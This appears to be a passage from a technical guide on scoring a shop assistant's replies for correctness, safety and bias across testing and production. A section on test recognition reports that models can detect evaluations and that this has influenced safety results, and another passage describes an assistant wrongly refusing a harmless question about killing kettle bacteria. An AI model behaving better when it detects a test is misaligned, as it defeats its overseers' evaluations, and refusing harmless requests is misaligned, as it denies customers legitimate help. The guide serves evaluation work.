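| 100 sets of 14 plots | A general 0–5 scale | 0.84–0.91 (three models) | 4.2–7.1 points out of 70 |

The models could rank exam answers and plots reasonably well without a solution, but not essays. Giving the models marked examples brought their essay scores close to the human average but didn't improve the ranking, so the models had mostly learned what a typical mark looks like. The essays are a weak test of the models because the human markers barely agreed with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.05. The exam, school and textbook answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and students may make different mistakes.

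Yeadon and colleagues also examined the school and textbook answers on which all five models disagreed completely with the human mark. When the models were not given solutions, they gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero. Most of these answers looked plausible but had the wrong number. With solutions, the models made this error on only two answers. The reverse error, giving zero to an answer that deserved full marks, rose from 9 cases to 12. In one such case, the models rejected 9.361 yards because the solution gave 9.4.

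*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar strictness in legal question answering. Of all the answers, 10.8% were accepted by people but rejected by the judge, and only 0.9% were rejected by people but accepted by the judge. The judge marked 62% of the answers correct, while people marked 72% correct. A reference answer therefore needs to state what else is acceptable. For the shop, "the last day to return it was June 3" should pass if that date matches the 14-day rule.

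### When the reference is the problem

The false solutions made marking much less accurate, because the models tended to follow them even when the answer being marked was right. The instruction to mark strictly against the solution probably contributed. Similarly, if the shop changes the rule but forgets to update its test set, a judge may fail the correct reply "14 days" because the reference still gives 30.

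Older judges sometimes made the opposite mistake and ignored the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by whatever reference they received. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. A newer judge is therefore less likely to apply an old rule it learned in training instead of the new 14-day rule in the reference, but keeping references up to date also becomes more important.

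A correct reference can also mislead a judge if it is only one of many good answers. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a human-written summary along with the news article, the share of correct sentences it flagged rose from 31% to 70%. They think the judge treated anything missing from the human summary as unsupported. For an open question such as how to clean headphones, the shop would do better to store two or three required facts than a complete reference answer.

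### Finding the right answer after the conversation

People can label a random sample of live replies a few days later, using the policy that applied when the assistant replied. With 200 labels and a pass rate of 90%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Adding judge scores can narrow it by a limited amount. In a worked example from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, combining 30 human labels per condition with judge scores gave about the same precision as 47 human labels alone. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the labels needed by more than half.

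The team can also write reference answers for the live questions it adds to its test set. Writing them from scratch is slow. Krumdick and colleagues' finance experts needed about an hour for each question and answer. Checking a model's draft may be enough. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its verified answers raised the judges' average kappa from 0.46 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references. The checking is essential because 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that Krumdick and colleagues took from an existing benchmark were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

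For some questions, code can produce the reference immediately. The shop's records contain the item's category, its delivery date and the rule in force, which determine the last day for a return. A model can extract the deadline from the assistant's reply, and code can compare the two dates. The shop should write and test this calculation separately instead of reusing the assistant's query, since Han and colleagues' judge missed many errors when it could inspect only the system's queries. Even then, a wrong entry in the rules table would cause errors in both the assistant's reply and the reference.

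Later events provide weaker evidence. If the customer sends back the headphones and the warehouse refuses them, the assistant probably gave the wrong window. Repeated contact is less specific. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are wrong, and 40% of the customers who received them write again within a week, compared with 10% of the others. The shop would then have 115 repeat contacts, 20 of which followed a wrong reply. Reading those conversations would turn up errors more than three times as often as reading a random sample, but it would miss the other 30 wrong replies. A customer who is wrongly told that it is too late may simply keep the headphones, so the shop shouldn't treat silence as a sign that the reply was correct. (Whether such events show that a new version helps users is a separate question.)

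### Whether one correctness scorer can serve both settings

One scorer can measure correctness in both development and production if it has an equally reliable source for the right answer in each. The deadline calculation meets this condition, and so does the earlier judge with the return rules in its prompt, as long as someone updates the prompt when the rules change. A judge that uses reference answers in development but only retrieved pages in production measures correctness in the first case and something closer to groundedness in the second, so the shop should give the two scores different names.

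For questions that neither the records nor a written rule can settle, the shop can run the same groundedness and relevance scorers in development and production. It can measure correctness on the test set and on a labeled sample of live replies. It can also estimate which errors the live judge misses by scoring the same test replies with and without the reference answers. The test should include replies based on outdated pages, because a judge without references is especially likely to pass them.

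## Scoring safety when harmful responses are rare

A safety scorer can usually recognize a threat or a slur without a reference answer, so it can run unchanged on test cases and live traffic. But as the return-window example showed, precision falls when errors are rarer in live traffic than in the test set. For safety the drop is very large, because test sets contain many harmful responses and a shop's assistant almost never writes one.

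### Classifiers, guard models and policy judges

A moderation classifier is a model trained on labeled text to estimate how likely a passage is to belong to each of several harmful categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that returns a score and a yes/no flag for 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier, ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These results date from September 2024 and depend on how common harmful text was in the test data, so they don't predict precision on a shop's traffic.

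A guard model is a language model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe, usually under a fixed list of harms. Alibaba's Qwen team trained one, Qwen3Guard, on 1.19 million examples (Qwen, 2025). It checks both user messages and responses for eight kinds of harm, and also checks user messages for attempts to override the application's instructions. If the verdict depends on context, it labels the content "controversial", which developers can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

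The largest version has an average F1 score of 90.0 on seven English sets of user prompts, using the better mode's score for each set. Averaging the published scores for either mode alone gives about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard. A team that chose its mode by testing on one set could end up with the worse mode for another. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, strict mode scored 68.9 and loose mode 82.8, while on Aegis strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0.

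A fixed list can also omit the harms that matter most to a business. Suppose a customer writes that their new kettle sparks, and the assistant tells them to dry the base and keep using it. The reply is dangerous, but it contains no violence, crime or sexual content, so a guard model may well pass it. A policy judge takes a written policy as input along with the text, so the business can add a rule against advising customers to keep using a product that sparks, smokes or overheats.

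OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for two policy judges, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. In one internal test, the judges received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if its verdict on every policy was right. The larger judge scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, about the same as the general-purpose GPT-5-thinking at 43.2%. On an easier public test, both judges had an F1 score of 82.9%. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the judges, and that they can be too slow and expensive to run on everything.

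Policy judges can be much smaller. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model that answers one yes/no question about a piece of content. It turns the model's raw values for "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1:

score = exp(yes) ÷ (exp(yes) + exp(no))

By default, a score above 0.5 counts as "yes". The model's average F1 score was 84.9% on text safety benchmarks and 91.3% on a test of whether it answers the specific question asked. In that test, it had to answer "no" when asked whether a description of a kidnapping showed physical violence, even though the text was harmful. A language model wrote the test examples, so a rule about sparking kettles would still need its own test on real conversations.

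### One scorer, two rates of harm

Suppose a scorer flags 95% of harmful responses (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of harmless ones (its specificity). The table shows what it flags in a test set where half the responses are harmful and in a day of live traffic where one in 1,000 is harmful.

| | Test set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful responses | 500 | 1,000 |
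| Harmful responses flagged | 475 | 950 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 10 | 19,980 |
| Total flagged | 485 | 20,930 |
| Precision | 97.9% | 4.5% |

The general formula, where p is the share of responses that are harmful, is:

precision = sensitivity × p ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When p is small, a scorer's precision depends far more on its specificity than on its sensitivity. If the scorer caught every harmful response, its live precision would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%. If its specificity rose to 99.9% instead, precision would rise to 49%. When Pinterest measures how often users see content that breaks its rules, it tunes its LLM judges' prompts to minimize false positives, subject to a limit on how much sensitivity they may lose (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM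 Labeling*).

A balanced test set is usually too small to measure specificity this precisely. If a scorer flags none of 500 harmless responses, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6% (a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of cases). On live traffic, that rate would produce nearly 6,000 false flags and a precision of about 14%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 harmless responses with no false flags. These are easy to collect because almost any random sample of live replies will do, but someone has to check the few that the scorer flags.

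### Choosing a threshold for live traffic

Raising the threshold makes the scorer flag fewer responses. Suppose a higher threshold reduces sensitivity to 70% but increases specificity to 99.95%. On the balanced test set, the F1 score falls from 96% to 82%, so a team choosing by F1 on that set would keep the lower threshold. On live traffic, the F1 score rises from 9% to 64%. The scorer now flags about 1,200 responses a day, of which 58% are harmful, but it misses 300 harmful responses instead of 50.

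The right choice depends partly on who reads the flags. At one minute each, 20,930 flags take 349 hours, or a full day's work for 44 people. Nearly all the flagged responses would be harmless, so reviewers might start dismissing flags without reading them carefully. At the higher threshold, 1,200 flags take 20 hours.

The shop could also have a slower policy judge check every reply the first scorer flags. At the $0.00156 per call used earlier, this would cost about $33 a day, compared with $1,560 to check every reply. OpenAI does something similar internally, using small classifiers to select what its policy judge checks. If the second judge had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 903 harmful and 400 harmless replies would remain flagged, for a precision of 69%. Both models would probably misjudge some of the same replies, such as advice on sharpening knives, so the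 real precision would be lower. The second judge also can't catch the 50 harmful replies that the first scorer missed.

As a guardrail at the original threshold, the scorer would block 21 good replies for every harmful one. A shop might accept that ratio to stop replies that encourage self-harm, but hardly to stop mildly rude ones. It could make wrongly blocked replies less disruptive by passing the customer to a human agent instead of showing an error. If the scorer returns a separate score for each category, the shop could also set a separate threshold for each.

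### Sampling more where the risk is high

Even after scoring every reply, the shop can't be sure how many are harmful, because people still have to check the flagged replies and look for harmful ones the scorer missed. Checking a uniform random sample works poorly when harmful replies are rare. If 0.1% of replies are harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain one on average and none 37% of the time. Even with 5,000 replies, the margin of error is about 0.09 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. When people very rarely see a type of violation, Meta can sometimes give only an upper limit on how often they see it.

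Pinterest's remedy is to sample risky content more often and correct for this afterwards. Each item gets a weight based on how many times users saw it and on a risk score from an existing safety model. Heavier items are more likely to enter the day's sample, which a language model then labels against the written policy. Each labeled item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If every reply at the shop has one reader, the estimate is:

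estimated rate = sum of (yᵢ ÷ pᵢ) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ pᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if reply i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the reply's chance of selection. The risk score affects only which replies the system selects. A bad score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every reply, however safe it looks, has some chance of selection.

In production at Pinterest, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as weighting by the score itself did. With extreme weights, a few low-risk items that happen to be sampled can dominate the estimate.

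A simpler version for the shop uses only two groups, the replies the scorer flagged and those it passed. The team labels 1,000 from each.

| | Replies | Labeled | Harmful among those labeled | Each labeled reply represents | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,930 | 1,000 | 45 | 20.93 | 942 |
| Not flagged | 979,070 | 1,000 | 0 | 979.07 | 0 |

The estimate is 942 harmful replies, close to the true 1,000. The team has 45 real cases to study, whereas a uniform sample of 2,000 would have contained about two. Without the weights, the team would have estimated that 2.3% of all replies were harmful (45 out of 2,000).

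The zero in the second row is the weak point. A single harmful reply there would have doubled the estimate, and finding none in 1,000 is still consistent with as many as 2,900 across the whole group. The shop should therefore keep labeling unflagged replies and combine several weeks. After a month it would have read 30,000 and could expect to find one or two of the harmful replies that its scorer misses. (If a judge does the labeling, its own errors also distort the estimate, so people need to check some of its labels.)

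### Long conversations, help pages and other languages

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same on live traffic, but recent studies give good reasons to doubt this. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard configurations on harmful passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text of increasing length. The table shows the share of harmful inputs that four of these configurations caught.

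| Guard | About 250 words | About 4,000 words | About 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 56.5% | 39.3% | 10.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Across all 15, sensitivity fell by an average of 50 points between the shortest and longest inputs, while specificity hardly changed. When Chen and colleagues lengthened the inputs with copies of the harmful passage instead of harmless text, sensitivity fell by only 18 points, so most of the loss came from the harmless text rather than from length alone. A customer's chat rarely reaches 32,000 words, but a trace with several help pages and order records could easily reach 4,000.

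Splitting long inputs into pieces and checking each one raised the average result of six guards by 22%, but every piece is another chance for a false flag.

Even a single retrieved document can change a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on harmful requests with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on requests and 8.4% of verdicts on responses, and most changes that the researchers could check turned a right verdict into a wrong one. More careful reasoning and a warning in the prompt helped only slightly. For general safety criteria, the shop should probably give the scorer only the customer's message and the reply, on its test set and on live traffic, though the scorer may need more of the conversation to apply the sparking-kettle rule.

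Thresholds don't carry over well between languages either. In results from *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the smallest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 41.7 in loose mode and 75.5 in strict mode on one multilingual set of prompts, but 80.3 and 83.1 on another. The assistant's own behavior also varies by language, and it isn't always safest in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were easier to push into harmful answers in English than in languages with little training data. A shop that sells in several countries should therefore test both the assistant and the scorer in each language.

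A safety classifier can also score well on a benchmark because it was trained on the same or similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public test prompts but 33.8% on 145 newly written ones, while IBM's Granite Guardian scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts.

False positives deserve the same attention. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, highlights the lowest false positive rates only among guards that catch at least half of the harmful content, because a guard that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged 19% of the safe examples among Chen and colleagues' short inputs, and Qwen3Guard's strict mode flagged 15%. Those examples came from safety benchmarks, which often include harmless text that looks dangerous, so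 the rates on questions about returns should be much lower.

The assistant can also mistake a harmless request for a harmful one and refuse it. If a customer asks how to kill the bacteria in a kettle and the assistant refuses because the question mentions killing, a safety scorer will pass the reply because it contains nothing harmful. An assistant that refused every question would have a perfect safety score. The shop therefore needs a separate scorer for refusals. Qwen3Guard already reports whether a response is a refusal, and the shop can prompt a policy judge to do the same. A refusal that follows a message the guard classifies as safe is a good candidate for human review.

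### When the model recognizes a test

Scores may also differ between development and production because the assistant behaves differently. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some safety evaluations. If a model produces fewer harmful responses when it detects a test, the same scorer will correctly report less harm before release than after.

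Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or from ordinary use. It labeled 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Much of the difference came from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Recognizing a test when asked doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but the models were also far more likely in safety tests than in ordinary use to reason about how someone might be checking them.

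The OpenAI researchers' alternative is a form of the backtesting described earlier. They take a random sample of recent conversations with identifying details removed, delete everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. The detector labeled only 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests. Automated graders with fixed prompts count each kind of bad behavior in the simulated conversations and again in live traffic after release, so researchers can check the first count, as a forecast, against the second.

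When the rate of a kind of bad behavior changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts chosen because they had caused failures before. But its predictions of GPT-5.4's actual rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a behavior that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. The main cause seems to have been that the test setup generated replies differently from the live system, which using the same grader in both couldn't fix.

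A shop could use this method with its own past conversations and stored order lookups. Before launch it has no chatbot conversations, but it could start from customers' chats with human agents. Public conversations are a cruder substitute. OpenAI found that forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were off by a factor of about three on average. A simulation can also miss very rare harm. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so the shop still needs tests that deliberately provoke dangerous replies.

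### Sharing the policy and scorer

The shop can use the same judge and the same policy on dangerous products in development and production, and show the judge the same parts of each conversation. But the production threshold should be set on labeled live traffic, because only that has the real mix of harmless replies. If the team stores the judge's raw scores as well as its verdicts, it can use the same judge with a low threshold on the test set, where someone can read every flagged reply, and a higher one on live replies.

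The test set and live traffic also need different sampling plans. The test set needs enough provoked failures to measure sensitivity and several thousand ordinary replies to measure specificity. The shop should report the two figures separately, since a combined pass rate depends mostly on how many replies of each kind it chose to include. On live traffic, it should label mostly high-risk replies plus a steady random sample of the rest, and store each reply's chance of selection so that it can reweight the results later.

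## Scoring bias in single responses, matched pairs and groups

A safety scorer can find a slur by reading one reply, but detecting unequal treatment may require comparing replies. Suppose a customer named Emily tells the shop that a new kettle arrived with a dented lid, and the assistant apologizes and offers a $40 credit. A customer named Lakisha sends the same message and gets the same apology, but a $25 credit. Neither reply contains an insult or a stereotype, and the shop allows credits of up to $50, so a scorer that checks one reply at a time for bias passes both.

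Teams use "bias" for at least three different things, and the developers of general chatbots now measure political slant as well.

| Kind of bias | What the team scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced content | One reply, usually with a judge | Biased replies ÷ all replies |
| Different treatment | Two replies to the same request, with only a group attribute changed | Mean difference over all pairs |
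| Unequal rates | Many replies to each group | Error or service rate for group A minus the rate for group B |
| Political slant | One reply on a political topic, or replies to matched requests from opposing sides | Average slant score, or share of pairs that the model treats evenly |

Credits are one area where agents are likely to treat customers differently. In the simulated complaints in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures* (2026), agents often offered compensation before they understood what had gone wrong. The paper didn't test for bias, but an offer based on so little information could easily depend on the customer's name or writing style.

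### Averaging the difference over many pairs

One pair proves little, because Emily might get $25 on a second try. The shop therefore needs many complaints, each sent once under a name from each group:

mean difference = sum of (aᵢ − bᵢ) ÷ n

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the credits that the two groups' names receive for complaint i, and n is the number of complaints. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose the shop runs 200 complaints and finds a mean difference of $3, with a standard deviation of $18. The margin is about $2.50, so the true difference is probably between $0.50 and $5.50. With only 20 complaints, the margin would be almost $8, and a $3 difference could easily be due to chance. Code can read the amounts from the assistant's tool calls, so this scorer doesn't need a judge.

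Some studies average the size of each difference and ignore its direction. This detects an assistant that favors one group on kettles and the other on headphones, even when those differences cancel out in the formula above. But it also counts ordinary randomness as bias. If the assistant tossed a coin to offer each customer $25 or $40, half the pairs would differ by $15, and the average difference would be $7.50 without any bias. The shop can measure this baseline by sending each complaint twice under the same name.

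When replies differ in words instead of dollars, a judge has to decide whether the difference matters. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, describe how OpenAI had GPT-4o compare replies to users with different names. Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtract one rate from the other:

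net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

In this example the net rate is zero. In their results for GPT-4o-mini, reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as the expected kind, so chance explained little of what the judge found.

### Replaying real questions under other names

Live traffic has no matched pairs, because each customer writes about one order in their own words and nobody knows what the assistant would have offered the same person under another name. The closest substitute is to take real questions, change the attribute being tested, such as the customer's name, and generate new replies.

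Eloundou and colleagues tested six models on 66 tasks, using 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT users and names that Americans associate with women or men and with four racial or ethnic groups. On a random sample of chats, every model had a net rate of harmful gender stereotypes below 0.1%. But on requests to write a story, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of replies, including accuracy and clarity.

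They replayed only the first message of each chat, because after a different first reply the user might have written something else, and the rest of the stored conversation may no longer fit. This rules out the shop's complaints in which the assistant asks for a photo before it offers a credit, unless the team simulates the customer's answer.

Where the application stores the name also matters. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini's rates of harmful stereotypes were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory of past chats as when it came from a profile the user wrote. The shop should insert the new name wherever the live assistant would find it, probably in the order record and email address as well as the greeting. The shop also has to disconnect the tool that issues credits, or the test will issue real ones.

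Changing a customer's name doesn't change what the customer wrote. If a customer named Emily writes in a regional dialect, the message is still in that dialect after the team changes the name to Lakisha. People in different groups may write differently and ask about different things, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any bias that results from these differences.

Replay also uses private conversations for a purpose customers may not expect. The OpenAI researchers used only chats for which they had permission and removed identifying details. They had the judge read the chats and published only totals. When they needed people to check the judge, they used public chats.

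OpenAI still runs a name test on new models, but with a fixed set of prompts. According to OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the set has more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini, and it compares only male and female names. The prompts are about ten times as likely as ordinary traffic to reveal bias, so the company divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. The right divisor could change from one model to the next, because a new model may show less bias than GPT-4o-mini on these prompts and more on others.

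Results for the underlying model can't show whether the shop's application is biased, because the shop's own prompt and tools determine who gets a credit. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies that deploy AI systems should run their own fairness evaluations, because these companies are closer to the users.

### Comparing groups in live traffic

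The shop can also compare outcomes for real groups of customers instead of using matched pairs. Suppose 58% of complaints from group A end in a credit, compared with 52% from group B. The margin of error for this difference comes from the same formula used earlier to compare the October and November samples.

| Complaints that ended in a credit | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| About electronics | 420 of 600 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
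| About kitchen goods | 160 of 400 (40%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| All | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |

The gap is six points with a margin of error of about 4.4, so it is probably not chance. But the assistant treated the groups identically within each category, and the gap arose because group A bought more electronics. A larger sample won't remove this confounding.

Comparing customers with similar cases helps, but the team has to choose the categories carefully. Suppose the assistant asks group B for a photo of the damage more often, and some of those customers give up. If the shop compares only customers who sent a photo, it leaves out those who gave up and misses the bias.

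The shop also needs to know which group each customer belongs to, but most shops don't record race or religion. Guessing from names produces errors that usually make a gap look smaller. If the two groups are equally large and the guess is right for 80% of each, a true gap of ten points will show up as about six. Guessing also creates a sensitive record about every customer. Microsoft's bias scorer would mark down an assistant for inferring someone's social group without evidence, so it would be inconsistent for the team to do the same. A voluntary survey avoids guessing, though the people who answer may not be typical. It is safer to start with attributes the shop needs anyway, such as the language of the conversation.

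Error rates also seem most likely to differ by language. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question correctly in Standard American English but gets the same question wrong in African American English. Earlier work that Eloundou and colleagues cite found that GPT-4 was less accurate for users whose profiles described them as less educated or less proficient in English. The shop can use its existing correctness scorer to calculate the equivalent figure, the share of answers in each language that give the wrong return window.

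### Political slant in one answer or two

Developers have a commercial reason to measure political slant. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), a US executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI out of government, but it was unclear how companies could comply.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a scorer for single answers. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

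- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. The worst of the earlier models, o3, scored 0.138. The models were least neutral when answering strongly worded liberal questions.

OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of live traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. The same scorer worked in both settings, but the two results measure different things. The test score is the average severity of bias on deliberately difficult questions, while the live figure is a share of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

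As with the credits, a scorer that sees one answer at a time can miss bias. A model could write a brilliant essay for one party and a dull one for the other, and each might look acceptable alone. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) therefore uses pairs of requests, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,350 pairs on 150 topics for whether both answers had similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97%, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Sonnet 4.5 itself on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. It also ran some models with their usual instructions and others without, which can change the results noticeably.

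Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of verdicts and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The models' verdicts are consistent, but two models can share a slant or apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a check on 250 prompts, GPT-5 passed some pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders disagreed most over Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

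Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias. Another approach is to ask users. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt produced answers that more of them trusted. Perceived slant could easily differ from actual slant, since a user may see an accurate answer as slanted.

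The shop needs little of this. Its assistant should probably decline political questions, and a few matched pairs would show whether it is equally polite to both sides when it declines.

### When the scorer treats groups differently

All these measurements assume that the scorer is fair. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong return window in 10% of replies to each of two groups, and the judge catches 80% of those errors in both. But the judge also wrongly fails 5% of good replies to group A and 15% of good replies to group B, perhaps because it misreads group B's questions. It will flag 12.5% of replies to group A and 21.5% of replies to group B, so the shop would see a nine-point gap that its assistant had not caused. If the judge instead wrongly failed more good replies to group A, it could hide a real gap in which the assistant made more errors for group B.

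There is good evidence that models rate dialects unequally. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits such as intelligence and politeness. Each pair had one tweet in African American English and one in Standard American English with the same meaning. When the models rated each tweet separately, they gave the African American English versions worse scores on nearly every trait. For articulateness, the mean difference was 0.59 to 0.69 times the standard deviation of the differences, which counts as a medium effect.

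Putting the two tweets side by side generally widened the gap. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about 52%, although the increase was not consistent across the other versions of Llama tested. A pairwise judge may therefore introduce unequal treatment, even though it seems the natural tool for finding it. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the side-by-side gap further. Instructing them to be fair reduced it in most cases, but not reliably.

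The effect may be smaller for the shop's judge, because it grades the assistant's replies and the tweets stood in for customers' messages. It probably won't disappear, because the judge usually reads the customer's message too. In other languages, the judge may mark down the reply itself, since studies cited in *Fairness or Fluency* (2026) found that judges give lower scores to text in languages with little training data.

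Judges can also recognize bias better for some groups than for others. Eloundou and colleagues compared several judges' ratings of harmful stereotypes with people's average ratings. The table shows the correlation for three of these judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judge | Women and men | Asian and White | Black and White | Hispanic and White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
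| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.09 |

The samples were small (50 pairs for gender), and all three judges are now old. Still, a team that checked GPT-4o only on gender would have trusted it far too much on stereotypes about Hispanic users. GPT-4o also labeled almost any difference as harmful when the researchers told it which group had received which reply. It often did so again after they swapped the groups, which contradicted its first label. The problem was reduced when they hid the groups and made the judge work out which reply a stereotype would assign to which group.

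The shop can test its own judge with matched pairs by keeping the assistant's reply fixed, rewriting only the customer's message in another dialect, and scoring both versions. Any consistent difference comes from the judge. People who speak the dialect should do the rewriting, because *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that artificial versions understate the effect of real dialect. All six models in that paper were more likely to continue African American English text in Standard American English, so a model may write poor test messages.

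### Which bias scorers can run in both settings

A judge that checks a single reply for prejudiced content or political slant needs no matched pair and no customer data, so the shop can run it unchanged on test cases and live traffic. As with safety, the shop should expect few true positives on live traffic and set the threshold accordingly.

The shop can run the matched-pair scorer before every release and, perhaps once a month, on recent live questions with the names changed. Either way, the scorer grades newly generated replies, so its results don't show whether the credit Lakisha actually received was fair. For group rates, the shop can use the same correctness scorer in development and production once it has checked the scorer's errors for each group. It should compare the groups on live traffic, because the team decides who appears in the test set.

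For credits, the shop can avoid most of the problem by writing down the amount due for each kind of damage. Code can then compare every offer with that amount, before and after release, without knowing anything about the customer. Under a rule of $40 for a dented lid, Lakisha's $25 would fail without being compared with another customer's offer. The assistant could still describe one customer's dent as a scratch, so the shop would need matched pairs to test how it classifies damage.

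## Testing a scorer against human judgment

The shop can't tell how often its return-window judge is wrong until people grade some of the same replies. This takes a few days of staff time. They have to repeat part of the grading on live traffic, because a judge that does well on the test set may do worse there.

### From sampled traces to a tested judge

Count a good reply as the positive. Sensitivity is then the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. The team can measure both as follows:

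1. Draw about 300 traces at random from test runs and save everything the judge will receive with each one. If few of them are failures, add some from past complaints.
2. Have two people who know the returns policy label every trace pass or fail, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdicts.
3. Measure how often the two people agree. If they often disagree, clarify the criterion and label again.
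4. Settle the remaining disagreements, then set aside a third of the traces for tuning and the rest for testing. Keep traces from the same conversation together.
5. Edit the judge's prompt until it does well on the tuning traces. Any graded examples in the prompt must come from these.
6. Run the judge once on the test traces and count its mistakes. If the team then edits the prompt to fix those mistakes, it needs new traces for the next test.
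7. Label a random sample of production traces and run the judge on them with only the evidence it has in production.

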